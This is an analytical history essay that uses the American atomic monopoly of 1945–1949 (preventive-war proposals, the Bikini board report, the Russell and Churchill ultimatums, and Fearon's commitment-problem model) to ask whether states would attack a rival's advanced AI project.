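# Would States Strike Preventively at a Rival's Advanced AI Project? The Evidence of the Atomic Monopoly, 1945–1949

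## The question, the terms and the American atomic monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, a period historians call the atomic monopoly, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to build the bomb too, and over those four years the two wartime allies became enemies. Some Americans wanted to attack while the advantage lasted, but the United States did not. The episode bears on a question that governments' advisers have begun to ask about artificial intelligence: if a state came close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, would a rival attack the project before it succeeded?

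In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recalled that the philosopher Bertrand Russell had once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and argued that leaders who fear a rival's breakthrough in AI may likewise consider sabotage or attacks on data centres. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.) They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), came closer to practice. It recommended, among other things, an exercise in which officials would work out at what point and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese project. Three months earlier, the American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI in Beijing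 and told their officials to open a channel for talks, so the recommendation was not a response to a crisis.

### The terms

A preventive war is one that a state starts to keep a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 fits this definition. The United States was not about to attack, but an embargo was draining Japan's oil and American shipyards were outbuilding Japan's, so Japanese leaders thought that waiting could only weaken them. A pre-emptive attack is one that a state starts because it believes its rival is about to attack. In June 1967, after Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground and defended the attack as pre-emptive, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to invade. The policy paper *Preemptive and Preventive War* also distinguishes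 a single strike from a campaign. A state might bomb one data centre or set out to disarm a whole country, and either could be preventive.

Prevention and pre-emption differ in what the attacker believes the rival will do next. American officers of the 1940s often blurred the distinction, and so do some of their historians. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes preventive war as striking an enemy that seemed to threaten the country with strategic air attack, which also covers a good deal of pre-emption. One officer it discusses wanted the public ready to support action against an enemy that was preparing to strike. Another thought that an enemy committed an act of war merely by building a force to eventually destroy America. Only the second was plainly arguing for preventive war, so a list of its advocates that ignores the difference will be too long.

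Sabotage is secret damage to a rival's project, such as a cyberattack that spoils the training of an AI model. Hendrycks and colleagues also apply the word to physical strikes on data centres. It is more useful to keep the two apart, because the victim of sabotage may never learn who did it, or even that anyone did, while a government whose data centre has been hit by missiles knows it was attacked and by whom.

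Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither term describes power between states. Writers on AI use "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Hendrycks and colleagues use "strategic monopoly" in much the same sense, and think sole possession of superintelligence might bring it. CNAS is more doubtful, because a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. The atomic monopoly partly supports this doubt. The United States alone had the most destructive weapon ever made, but Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, calls its atomic capability before 1950 largely a "paper tiger", because the air force had so little means of using it.

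### From Hiroshima to the Soviet test

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. On 15 November, President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep such weapons to itself, a point Truman quoted in a public statement in 1949 (Truman Library, 1949). From the first months of the monopoly, therefore, officials expected it to end, but they disagreed about when.

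The same three governments agreed that November to seek international control of atomic energy. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts the attempt. In Moscow in December, the Soviet Union accepted a United Nations commission, provided that on security matters it answered to the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, endorsed a plan for an international authority that would own the materials and plants a country could use to make bombs. Acheson's consultants had left out any mention of punishment to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, insisted on adding it. On 14 June he proposed to the United Nations that violators face penalties that no veto could block.

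Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on making, holding or using atomic weapons first and measures to check compliance only afterwards. Moscow would not accept controls while the United States had bombs, and Washington would not give them up until controls existed. The commission adopted its report, including Baruch's clause on the veto, by ten votes to none at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (A dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *Creating the Postwar World* is dated 30 December, but the Department of Energy gives the 31st.) The plan was dead by early 1947, although token debate went on into 1948.

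On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the western sectors of Berlin to traffic from western Germany. The airlift of supplies began two days later, and the blockade ended on 12 May 1949, according to Gammon's *The Berlin Airlift*. The U.S. Air Force's *The Berlin Airlift* judges that the agreement ending the blockade did not settle whether the Western powers had a right of free access to the city. This was the worst crisis of the monopoly years, and Stalin began it even though the United States could in theory have responded with atomic bombs.

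The Soviet Union tested its first atomic device on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan (National Security Archive, *JOE-1*, 2009). Radioactive traces in air samples led American scientists, after consultations, to conclude that the explosion was Soviet (Burr, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*). The director of central intelligence sent Truman a first, cautious report on 9 September, and Truman told the public on 23 September. Burr notes that the test came one to four years sooner than analysts had expected. Scholars of preventive war use the term "window" for the period in which a state believes it can still act against a rival from a position of advantage. In 1949, American officials held that belief for at least some days after the Soviet test had ended the advantage.

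### What officials left on paper

The quality of officials' papers matters because the question depends heavily on what those officials believed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, kept numbered files of memoranda and plans. Schnabel's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1945-1947* (1996), was based on these files after their declassification. They are the best evidence of what the chiefs recommended and when, but much poorer evidence of how the chiefs argued. According to the National Security Archive's *Joint Staff Letter, 25 January 1993* (1994), the chiefs' staff destroyed the minutes and transcripts of the chiefs' meetings, going back to 1947, in August 1974. About thirty pages of notes survive. For most of the monopoly, historians can read what the chiefs sent to the president but can seldom learn who had pressed for it.

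Officers draw up plans for wars that they hope not to fight, so a plan to bomb Soviet cities is no evidence of an intention to start the bombing. Such plans are also poor evidence of what the air force could do, because the Atomic Energy Commission kept the size of the stockpile so secret that the men planning the atomic offensive did not know it until the end of 1947. Battle recounts that the planners of Broiler, the 1947 war plan, counted on at least a hundred bombs, but the stockpile held about fifty in June 1948. Schnabel calls the planning documents of 1945–47 "embryonic and inconclusive" and adds that they received little official sanction.

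The State Department's published series, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, is far easier to use, and most writers on the period rely on it. Its rules, which date from 1925 and which the Office of the Historian still prints, forbid hidden deletions and concealing policy failures. But the Office of the Historian's *Cold War Normalcy, 1958–1979* reports that the compilers of the volumes for 1940 to 1951 worked mainly from the department's own files. They had almost no access to the papers in Truman's presidential library, and they found the Pentagon's answers to their requests "arbitrary, negative, and always time consuming". Even a 1946 Joint Chiefs paper on atomic energy is listed in the Office of the Historian's table of contents under the files of a committee on which the State Department sat. The department's historians gathered the CIA's early records only decades later, for a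 separate volume.

These gaps matter because a serious proposal to attack the Soviet Union would have left traces in military, intelligence and presidential papers, the papers the compilers saw least of. The volumes contain little about preventive war, but that is weak evidence that officials seldom discussed it.

Diaries are written closer to events. James Forrestal, the navy secretary who became the first secretary of defense in 1947, dictated notes on the meetings he attended. When a selection was published, *Time* observed that the notes were mostly reminders about other people and seldom recorded his own actions. Adam Matthew Publications' *Diaries of James V Forrestal, 1944-1949* puts the full typescript at five times the length of the printed book. A diary can also be sincere but wrong. Truman wrote in July 1945 that the first atomic target would be "a purely military one". In an interview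 with Thomas (2026) in *Q&A*, the historian Alex Wellerstein takes this as an honest record of what Truman thought he had decided, and concludes that Truman did not understand that Hiroshima was a city.

Memoirs are the least reliable of these sources on motive. Truman's memoir dismissed preventive war as foolish, but Gentile objects that Truman was reading back into the late 1940s a doctrine of deterrence that took shape only after 1950. Planners in the earlier years, he argues, had thought much more about winning a war than about deterring one. Truman may well have held the view all along, but the memoir alone cannot establish it. Wellerstein suspects that historians, too, have often filled gaps in the evidence with whatever makes sense in retrospect. Most assume that Truman saw the final order for the atomic strikes, for example, but Wellerstein has found no document from the time that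 proves it. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) reviews at length his recent book, which portrays a president who "plainly detested" nuclear weapons, quite unlike the hawk of popular memory. Truman's views matter most here because he would have had to order a preventive strike, and the archival evidence about them is still open to reinterpretation.

Soviet evidence is even thinner. The papers from Stalin's personal files used in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* mostly concern the last three months of 1946.

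### How far one case reaches

The monopoly is a single case from one country, and no preventive strike occurred. Several restraints were present at once: a small stockpile, a shrunken army, a president who disliked the weapon, a tradition against striking first, and allies within reach of Soviet troops. We cannot know whether the others would have prevented a strike if one had been absent.

The two cases also differ in who might attack. In the 1940s it was the leader, the state ahead in the decisive technology, and the laggard had no practical way of hitting American laboratories. Under MAIM, any state that fears another's bid for dominance may try to disrupt it, so the laggard has at least as strong a motive as the leader. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons today, which ought to make an open attack less likely than it was in 1948, but cyberattack gives them a cheaper and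 more deniable option than any Truman had.

Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread in American military thinking between 1945 and 1950 but never became official policy. The discussion is evidence that people are tempted to use a lead that is about to vanish, even in a democracy, and the lack of action is evidence about what held them back. Russell's proposal, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, shows only that the idea was discussed, since he held no office.

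Several conditions for a preventive strike need separate examination. A state must expect to lose its advantage and suffer for it, usually because the rising rival cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later, which political scientists call a commitment problem. It must know where the rival's project is and how close it is to success. Its weapons must be able to set the project back by enough to justify the war or retaliation that may follow. Its leader must be willing to strike first, and its public must be willing to tolerate it. Allies whose territory or support the attack requires must consent, or at least not break away. In the late 1940s, a surprising range of people made the case for war, which somebody had to do before any of these conditions could matter.

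## Who proposed preventive war and how far the proposals went

Between January 1946 and the end of 1948, several generals, an admiral, a philosopher and a former prime minister argued for using the atomic monopoly against the Soviet Union while it lasted. Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill, both out of office, mostly favoured an ultimatum: the West would make a demand and threaten war if Moscow refused. The officers mostly wrote about attacking without notice. Someone who proposes an ultimatum can sincerely hope for peace, since the rival may comply. But the threat works only if its author would carry it out, and a war that followed Moscow's refusal would have been preventive.

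Proposals also differed in who was supposed to act on them. An officer's lecture advocating a first strike commits nobody to anything, but a president who is asked for a decision must at least turn the proposal down. Most proposals made before the Soviet test were more like the lecture. One did become a request to the president, though the request was more limited than historians have sometimes supposed.

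### Officers who argued for striking first

General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote the plainest statement of the idea on 2 January 1946. He argued that if the United States were "ruthlessly realistic", it would not let any foreign power make or own atomic weapons unless that power was a firm ally that it trusted absolutely. If any other country began to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. Because the target would have been the rival's weapons project, this is the closest parallel in the period to the attacks on data centres that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss.

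Groves did not quite recommend it, however. He wrote in the conditional about what a ruthless country would do, and the choice he presented was between an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons and American supremacy in them. It is also unclear whom he was trying to persuade. His memorandum has no named recipient in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a compilation of official papers, whereas all his later memoranda there have one. Five days after he wrote it, the secretary of state put him on the Acheson committee, and in March he signed the letter submitting the committee's plan for international control.

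General Orvil Anderson thought that merely building a force for America's eventual destruction was "an overt act of war". The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of what bombing had achieved in the Second World War, included a volume on the air campaigns in the Pacific, written mainly by Anderson. That volume, which the government printed in 1947 and Gentile quotes, concluded that destroying such a force before the enemy could use it would be self-defence. Anderson named no country and proposed no operation. His definition would excuse an attack on almost any well-armed rival, because it depends on what the rival intends to do eventually, and a frightened government can always assume the worst.

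Anderson continued to make the argument at the Air War College, which he commanded from 1947. He taught officers that most bombers attacking the United States would get through, so the only defence was to destroy the industry that produced them. The air force removed him in 1950, after he recommended preventive war in an interview. His superiors seem to have minded the publicity more than the teaching, which had gone on for three years. The air force's professional journal printed similar arguments. Dale Smith wrote there in 1947 that the best defence was "the first offense in force", and in 1948 Colonel Matthew Deichelmann called for educating the public to support what amounted to pre-emption.

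Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie went further than any of them. On 8 April 1948 he sent a classified memorandum to the chairman of the General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the navy secretary. According to Gentile, Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic bombs. He also hinted that he would accept a surprise attack with bacteria if there was evidence that the Soviets intended to use biological weapons. Gentile reports no action on the memorandum, and Ofstie may not have held the view very firmly. In October 1949, when the navy was fighting the air force over the budget for long-range bombers, he told a congressional committee that strategic bombing was morally wrong.

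The evidence that Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer proposed preventive war is weaker. He was the Army Staff's director of plans and operations, and in January 1947 he told the National War College that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise. Gentile counts him with Anderson among those whose thinking led to preventive war, but the lecture, as Gentile describes it, proposed no response to the threat. A report that Wedemeyer signed later that year is a better guide to his opinion.

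Ofstie, who had also worked on the Bombing Survey, signed the same report, as did Thomas Farrell, who had been Groves's deputy in the Manhattan Project. A list of advocates inside the government therefore exaggerates how many people arrived at the argument independently.

### The Bikini report and its brackets

In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, mainly to test their effects on warships. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had appointed a seven-member board to evaluate the results, chaired by Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its instructions invited comments on strategy as well as on damage, and the board made full use of the invitation. It held its last meeting on 24 June 1947.

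The board reasoned that concealment and concrete could protect a few small installations but not a city, and that the country was too large for fighters and anti-aircraft guns to cover. An aggressor that struck suddenly with enough bombs might gain a large enough advantage to defeat a country that had started out stronger. Attack would therefore be the only general means of defence. The United States had traditionally waited for an enemy to strike, and the board thought this habit might be fatal in an atomic war.

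The board proposed a law under which Congress would define aggression and "incipient attack", including another country's readying of atomic weapons against the United States, and revise the definitions as circumstances changed. If the president, after consulting the Cabinet, judged that a country's actions met the definition, he would have a duty to order an atomic strike. Congress would also decide whether to keep the definitions secret.

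The board saw no need to amend the Constitution, since Congress would still hold the power to make war. That is hard to accept, because a president who launches a strike under standing orders, based on his own reading of a foreign country's preparations, is exercising most of that power. The board itself insisted that Congress could never delegate it.

Most of what the board proposed was pre-emption, since a country readying atomic weapons against another is, at least in its victim's eyes, about to attack. One paragraph, however, extended to preventive war. The board observed that processing and stockpiling fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium from which bombs are made, might be no act of aggression when one nation did it at one time, but might "call for swift action in the national defense" when another nation did it at another time. Attacking at that stage would be preventive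 because a country with a growing stock of plutonium may be years from using it. The Soviet Union started its first plutonium-producing reactor in June 1948, so a law of this kind passed early that year would have been tested within months if American intelligence had known about the reactor. The exercise that CNAS recommended, on when Washington might intervene against a Chinese AI project, would face the same difficulty of deciding which preparations, by which country, justify an attack.

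The report's proposed law would mostly have governed the years after the monopoly ended, since nobody could ready an atomic attack on the United States without atomic weapons. While the monopoly lasted, the board wrote, the United States could choose whether to use the bomb if some country had "the temerity" to attack. The text the board prepared for publication, which omits some paragraphs of the secret original, does not suggest bombing the Soviet Union before it could retaliate with atomic weapons. The National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016) describes the proposal as a licence for presidents to wage preventive war on adversaries that were acquiring nuclear weapons. The paragraph on fissionable material supports this description, but the rest is mostly about an enemy preparing to strike.

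Parsons told the Atomic Energy Commission in *Final Report of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Evaluation Board* (1947) that Forrestal, who was still navy secretary, had a copy of the board's report delivered to Truman's naval aide on 30 July 1947. This does not show that Truman read it. On 4 August the commission's staff recommended deletions, which they said would protect technical secrets and methods of long-range detection (Division of Military Application, *Final Report of the JCS Evaluation Board for Operation CROSSROADS*, 1947). They did not object to the idea of striking first.

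On 14 November the chiefs sent Compton a shortened text for publication, and he replied on 18 December. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report* (1947), which followed on 29 December, contains a memorandum recommending that the secretary of defense submit the text to the president. The chiefs had bracketed the passages on redefining aggression because they considered them "basically of a political nature and thus beyond their purview". They wanted Truman to consider those passages before he released the report, and to decide whether to release it at all. They wrote that it was suitable for the public from a military point of view. They did not ask him to send a bill to Congress or say whether they agreed with the board about striking first.

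The chiefs asked the president for a decision about publication, and Gentile's account of this step goes further than the paper supports. He writes that the chiefs agreed the president should consider reorienting national strategy to allow an offensive strike on the Soviet Union, and that they bracketed the paragraphs so that he could weigh this "crucial shift in policy". The chiefs did refer a political question to the president and, as Gentile says, did not try to discredit the proposal.

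One of the bracketed sentences set the aim of overwhelming an enemy "if he prepares an attack". Compton suggested that, if Truman wanted this removed, the public version should read "if he attacks", because the section would be very weak without some such statement. The chiefs agreed, so they were evidently ready to publish either version, even though the change replaced a first strike with retaliation.

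Compton cared more than the chiefs did about reaching the public. He told them that the board had achieved part of its purpose by bringing these matters to the president's notice, but that its members unanimously thought it their duty to inform the country as well. Before joining the board, he and Bradley Dewey, an industrial chemist, had reached an understanding with Forrestal that they could comment publicly on anything except military secrets. Dewey meant to make a statement before long. The board's draft press release was blunter than its report. It described a law directing the president "to launch an attack against any nation" that he and his Cabinet believed to be preparing an atomic attack on the United States.

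Forrestal, by then secretary of defense, added a covering letter for Truman. According to Gentile's summary, Forrestal explained that the bracketed portions concerned a law that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent or hinder an atomic attack. Forrestal was repeating the language of the board, whose own recommendation had used "atomic bomb retaliation" in the same odd sense, to mean retaliation for an attack that had not yet happened. Gentile instead reads the word as a hedge by a man who did not want to endorse preventive war outright. The letter shows that Forrestal understood the proposal and passed it on, but it is very weak evidence of whether he liked it.

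The report stayed secret. According to the National Security Archive, State and Defense officials did not want detailed public discussion of atomic warfare, and arguing openly for preventive war was diplomatically impossible. In January 1949 Compton, who by then chaired the Research and Development Board, which coordinated military research, returned to the subject in the board's *War Council Item on Bikini Report, BW, etc* (1949). He wanted a small, very senior committee to study the whole question again. He wanted its appointment kept from the public because he feared "a second embarrassing episode" if its recommendations for release "were also vetoed". He did not say who had issued the first veto. He still believed that the public should read the recommendation on when the United States could order a "counter-attack" before an enemy had attacked.

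The government kept the Bikini report secret until 1975, so officials did not have to answer it. These papers contain no decision by Truman on a first-strike law and no reply to the board's argument.

### Ultimatums from outside the government

Bertrand Russell had gone to prison in 1918 over his opposition to the First World War, so his views on war with the Soviet Union later surprised people. On 1 September 1945 he wrote to a friend, Gamel Brenan, that only an American war on Russia within the next two years could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it. In the magazine *Cavalcade* that October he came close to advocating it, proposing that the United States form a confederation, press the Soviet Union to join, and treat a refusal as grounds for war.

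Russell gave a fuller version in "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War", which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published in October 1946. He wanted an international government strong enough to prevent war. If the Soviet Union would not join willingly, he argued, the West should apply pressure, even at the risk of war. He thought it fairly certain that the Soviets would then agree. In May 1948 he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, that the countries which favoured international control should threaten Russia with war unless it accepted inspection. He now expected that a war would begin with the Soviet Union overrunning Western Europe and causing destruction that reconquest could not repair, but he still thought the war would be worth fighting.

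In 1953 Russell told *The Nation* that Communists had invented the story that he had supported preventive war. Marseille published Russell's letter to him the following year. In a 1959 BBC interview with John Freeman, Russell conceded that it was "entirely true" that he had once recommended such a war. He said he had hoped the Russians would give way, but that nobody can threaten war without being ready to have the bluff called.

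Bertrand Russell's 1953 denial that he had advocated preventive war was untrue but understandable. He had wanted the Soviet Union to accept inspection and had been willing to fight if it refused, which feels different from wanting to bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Russell as having proposed preventive nuclear strikes but leave out the demand for inspection, which was the part he cared about. No government took up his proposal.

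Churchill, then leader of the Opposition in Britain, was closer to power and less consistent. According to an FBI memorandum that Thomas Maier describes in *When Lions Roar* (2014), in 1947 he urged Styles Bridges, a Republican senator from New Hampshire, to press Truman to attack Russia, and suggested that a bomb on the Kremlin would leave the rest of the country without direction. That would have been a surprise attack, with no demand made first. But the report is second-hand, and Churchill liked to try out ideas on visitors.

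Churchill's remarks to Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London, are better documented, because Douglas reported them in an April 1948 letter to Lovett, the under secretary of state, which the State Department later printed. Churchill wanted the West to tell the Soviets that unless they left Berlin and withdrew from eastern Germany to the Polish frontier, "we will raze their cities". Like Russell's proposal, this was an ultimatum, but its demand was narrower. Douglas added that Lovett would know the suggestion's practical weaknesses better than he did.

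In October 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Churchill told the Conservative conference at Llandudno that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it stated its demands while it alone had the bomb. This public case for hard bargaining was milder than his private remarks, in which he talked of razing cities.

Any such ultimatum gives up surprise, which the Bikini board thought had acquired "supreme value" in atomic war. During the monopoly, a forewarned Soviet Union could not have bombed an American city first, but it could have dispersed its factories and sent its army west. Russell, at least, expected the westward advance.

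John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on the bomb and helped found game theory, appears on most lists of people who wanted a preventive war. The usual evidence is a remark that Clay Blair printed in *Life* in February 1957, the month von Neumann died. If others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, von Neumann would ask why not today, and if they proposed five o'clock, why not one. The remark is clear advocacy of attacking without first making a demand. But Blair dated it to 1950, after the Soviet test, and it rests on a journalist's recollection, so it is almost no evidence of what von Neumann urged on anyone while the monopoly lasted.

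### How seriously policy-makers took the idea

Historians disagree about how much the idea of preventive war mattered to policymakers. Gentile thinks it shaped planning. The war plans of the period all opened with a prompt air offensive, and air theory had long held that the side that bombs first gains the most. On this view, preventive war was a natural extension of what American airmen already believed.

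The link between the theory and the plans is weak, because a plan to bomb at once in a war is not a plan to start one. One maxim Gentile uses to illustrate the thinking, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit", comes from an interview with Anderson that Gentile's notes date to September 1943, when the United States was already at war. He also quotes a Joint Chiefs memorandum of February 1947, which warned that the United States must recognise early when a war was "practically at hand", because "early U.S. entry" would bring important military advantages. The word "entry" suggests joining a war that others had started, probably in Europe, or at most striking just before one began. The memorandum is therefore poor evidence of a plan to attack a country that was not about to fight.

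Gentile calls the notion of preventive war widespread, but he also quotes Bernard Brodie, a leading early nuclear strategist, who remembered it as a live issue before 1950 "among a very small but earnest minority of American citizens". Both can be right if the idea was widespread among air officers and rare elsewhere, and the surviving proposals fit that pattern fairly well.

Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) covers the question of preventive war from 1945 to 1955. In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988), Marc Trachtenberg concentrates on 1949 to 1954 and finds that worry about a shrinking lead ran throughout American strategy. The choice of dates matters because much of the evidence that senior officials weighed preventive war comes from after August 1949, when the monopoly had ended. It would be a mistake to read that debate back into 1946 or 1947.

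During the monopoly, men of high rank put the idea of preventive war in writing without apparent harm to their careers, so it was not unthinkable. But as far as the surviving record shows, none of them submitted a plan that named a date and the conditions for an attack, and nobody with the authority to order an attack asked for such a plan. The record is incomplete, because the chiefs' staff destroyed the minutes of their meetings, and a spoken recommendation to the president might have left no trace. Still, the chiefs had an opportunity in December 1947 to tell the president, in a top-secret paper, that they wanted the power to strike first. They told him instead that the question was political and not theirs to answer.

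## How an expected loss of advantage becomes a reason to strike

Almost everyone who argued about the atomic monopoly agreed that it would end, and that the United States would then be in a weaker position against the Soviet Union. That alone is a poor reason for war. War badly damages both sides, and two governments that can see a shift in power coming should be able to agree on terms that leave both better off than fighting would. An explanation of preventive war has to show why they fail to agree.

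### The commitment problem

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives an explanation that writers on AI still start from. A state that is growing stronger has good reason to promise its rival moderation, because it does not want to be attacked while it is still weak. The rival would accept the promise if it could rely on it, but no higher authority can enforce it, and the rising state will gain by demanding more once it is strong. The rival, whose relative power is declining, foresees this, so it disregards the promise and may prefer to fight while its chances are good.

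This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken. Fearon's two governments understand each other's motives perfectly, and they agree about who is stronger now and who will be later. Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in other kinds of war, including wars over territory that would strengthen whoever gained it. He argued that in each kind the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

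Fearon also argued, against the usual view, that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept from a stronger rival, even if that rival never attacks. His example was 1914, when Russia's army was growing and German and Austrian leaders expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which might break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia could not credibly promise to hold back. Fearon thought this fear had made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but had not caused the war by itself.

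Fearon's account does not fit most of the Americans who wanted to strike first in the 1940s. Anderson and the Bikini board feared a surprise atomic attack on American cities. The account fits Churchill and Russell better, since they wanted to settle the terms of peace while the West could still dictate them.

A rising state can sometimes escape the problem by giving up or limiting the source of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory might let others make matching gains so that they had less reason to attack it. The plan for international control of atomic energy would have worked similarly, because a country that did not own plants for making bomb material could not break a promise about how it used them. Moscow refused the plan, which would have required it to give up its future strength while Washington still had bombs.

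The declining state could also remove the need to attack now by binding itself to fight later rather than give in, since the rival's new strength would then win no concessions. This was hard to arrange in the 1940s. Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack make it much easier, which matters for the comparison with AI.

### When the shift is large enough

Fearon's model gives a condition for when a declining state gains by going to war. The declining state and its rising rival dispute a stake worth 1 in each period, such as a year. The rival would win a war now with probability p1 and a war in any later period with probability p2. The winner keeps the whole stake for good. Both states value next period's stake at δ times this period's, where δ is between 0 and 1. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c, measured in units of one period's whole stake.

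Holding the whole stake for ever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). If the declining state fights now, it wins this with probability 1 − p1 and pays c, so war is worth:

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c

If it waits, the rival will demand the largest share, x, that the declining state would rather concede than fight over. At that share, conceding and fighting are worth the same:

(1 − x)/(1 − δ) = (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c, so x = p2 + c(1 − δ)

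To keep the peace now, the most the rival can offer is the whole of this period's stake. Peace is therefore worth at most:

1 + δ(1 − x)/(1 − δ)

Putting in the value of x and multiplying through by 1 − δ shows that war beats the best available peace when:

δ·p2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

The left side measures how much the rival's prospects improve, and the right side is the threshold that the improvement must pass. The threshold rises with the cost of war and falls as states become more patient, because a patient state cares more about the many bad years after the shift.

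Suppose that the rival would now win with a probability of only 0.1 and that δ is 0.9. Three cases then look like this:

| Cost of war (c) | Rival's later chance (p2) | δ·p2 − p1 | Threshold | Value of war now | Best value of peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 | Strike |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 4 | 4.15 | Wait |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | −41 | 1 | Wait |

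With δ at 0.9, the whole stake held for ever is worth 10. A war that costs 5 therefore destroys half the value of everything in dispute, yet a sudden jump in the rival's strength still justifies it. A cost of 50 is five times what the stake is worth, as it might be in a nuclear exchange. The formula is valid only while x is no more than 1, because nobody can demand more than the whole stake, and a cost of 50 puts x far above that limit. War then never pays, however strong the rival becomes, because the declining state would do better even by handing over everything next year. With these values of p1 and δ, the same is true of any cost above 8.

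The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the rival's chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in yearly steps of 0.05, the condition is never met, because each year's loss is small enough for the rival to offset with concessions that year. The declining state never has reason to fight, although it ends up as weak as it would after the sudden jump.

The timing of the jump also matters. If the jump to 0.5 is certain but ten years away, the left side until then is 0.09 − 0.1, which is negative, so the declining state should wait. It has a reason to strike only in the last year before the jump. A government that believes the jump is far off can therefore accept the argument for preventive war and still do nothing for years, and if the jump comes sooner than it expects, it will miss its chance to strike.

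The model also assumes that victory permanently ends the rivalry. A strike that only delays the rival is worth less, so these numbers overstate the case for war.

### How long Washington expected the monopoly to last

In a January 1946 paper about the proposed United Nations commission on atomic energy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated how long a determined great power starting from scratch would need to make atomic explosives. They thought it could do so within five to seven years if the nations best able to produce the specialised equipment helped it, and within fifteen to twenty years if they did not. The paper named no country, but nobody was likely to equip a Soviet bomb project, so the longer range applied to Moscow. It implied a first Soviet bomb between 1961 and 1966.

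Officers drafted the paper after consulting the Manhattan District, which Groves commanded, and the long range came from him. He had been telling officials and Congress that the Soviets might need as long as twenty years. Truman may have been even more confident. In a much-repeated story about their meeting in October 1945, he asked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer when the Russians would have the bomb, then answered "never" himself. The story rests on later recollection, so it is weak evidence of what Truman believed.

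Scientists gave much shorter estimates. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, told the secretary of war in September 1944 that any nation with good technical and scientific resources could reach the American position in three or four years. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago under James Franck also thought that others might catch up in three or four years. The Soviet test came four years and three weeks after Hiroshima, close to both estimates.

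The Central Intelligence Agency, founded in 1947, made an estimate that fell in between. In July 1948 it told Truman that the Soviets might conceivably finish a bomb by mid-1950 but most probably would by mid-1953. It gave the same dates in July 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet test.

These dates suggest that expecting a long monopoly made the decision much less urgent. Groves, who had described how a ruthless country would destroy a rival's atomic project, also gave one of the longest estimates, so by his reckoning nobody had to decide that year. Russell, whose estimate in 1945 was two years, came closer to demanding action. In August 1949 the CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb was still almost four years away. If the right moment to strike is just before the rival's leap, American leaders did not know they had reached it, and they never had to decide whether to strike while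 believing the leap was imminent.

The timing of the later debate supports the same conclusion, since senior officials seem to have considered preventive war more seriously after the Soviet test. But the Soviet test was not the only reason the argument became more pressing, because the Korean War began in 1950 and the American stockpile was growing fast.

Expecting to lose the advantage soon did not make everyone want to fight. Franck's committee, which expected the advantage to be short-lived, urged international control. The chiefs expected it to last longer but also favored diplomacy. They wrote that American pre-eminence "will wane with the passage of time" and concluded that the United States should take the lead in establishing controls before other nations had atomic weapons, though they doubted that any inspection system could be made reliable.

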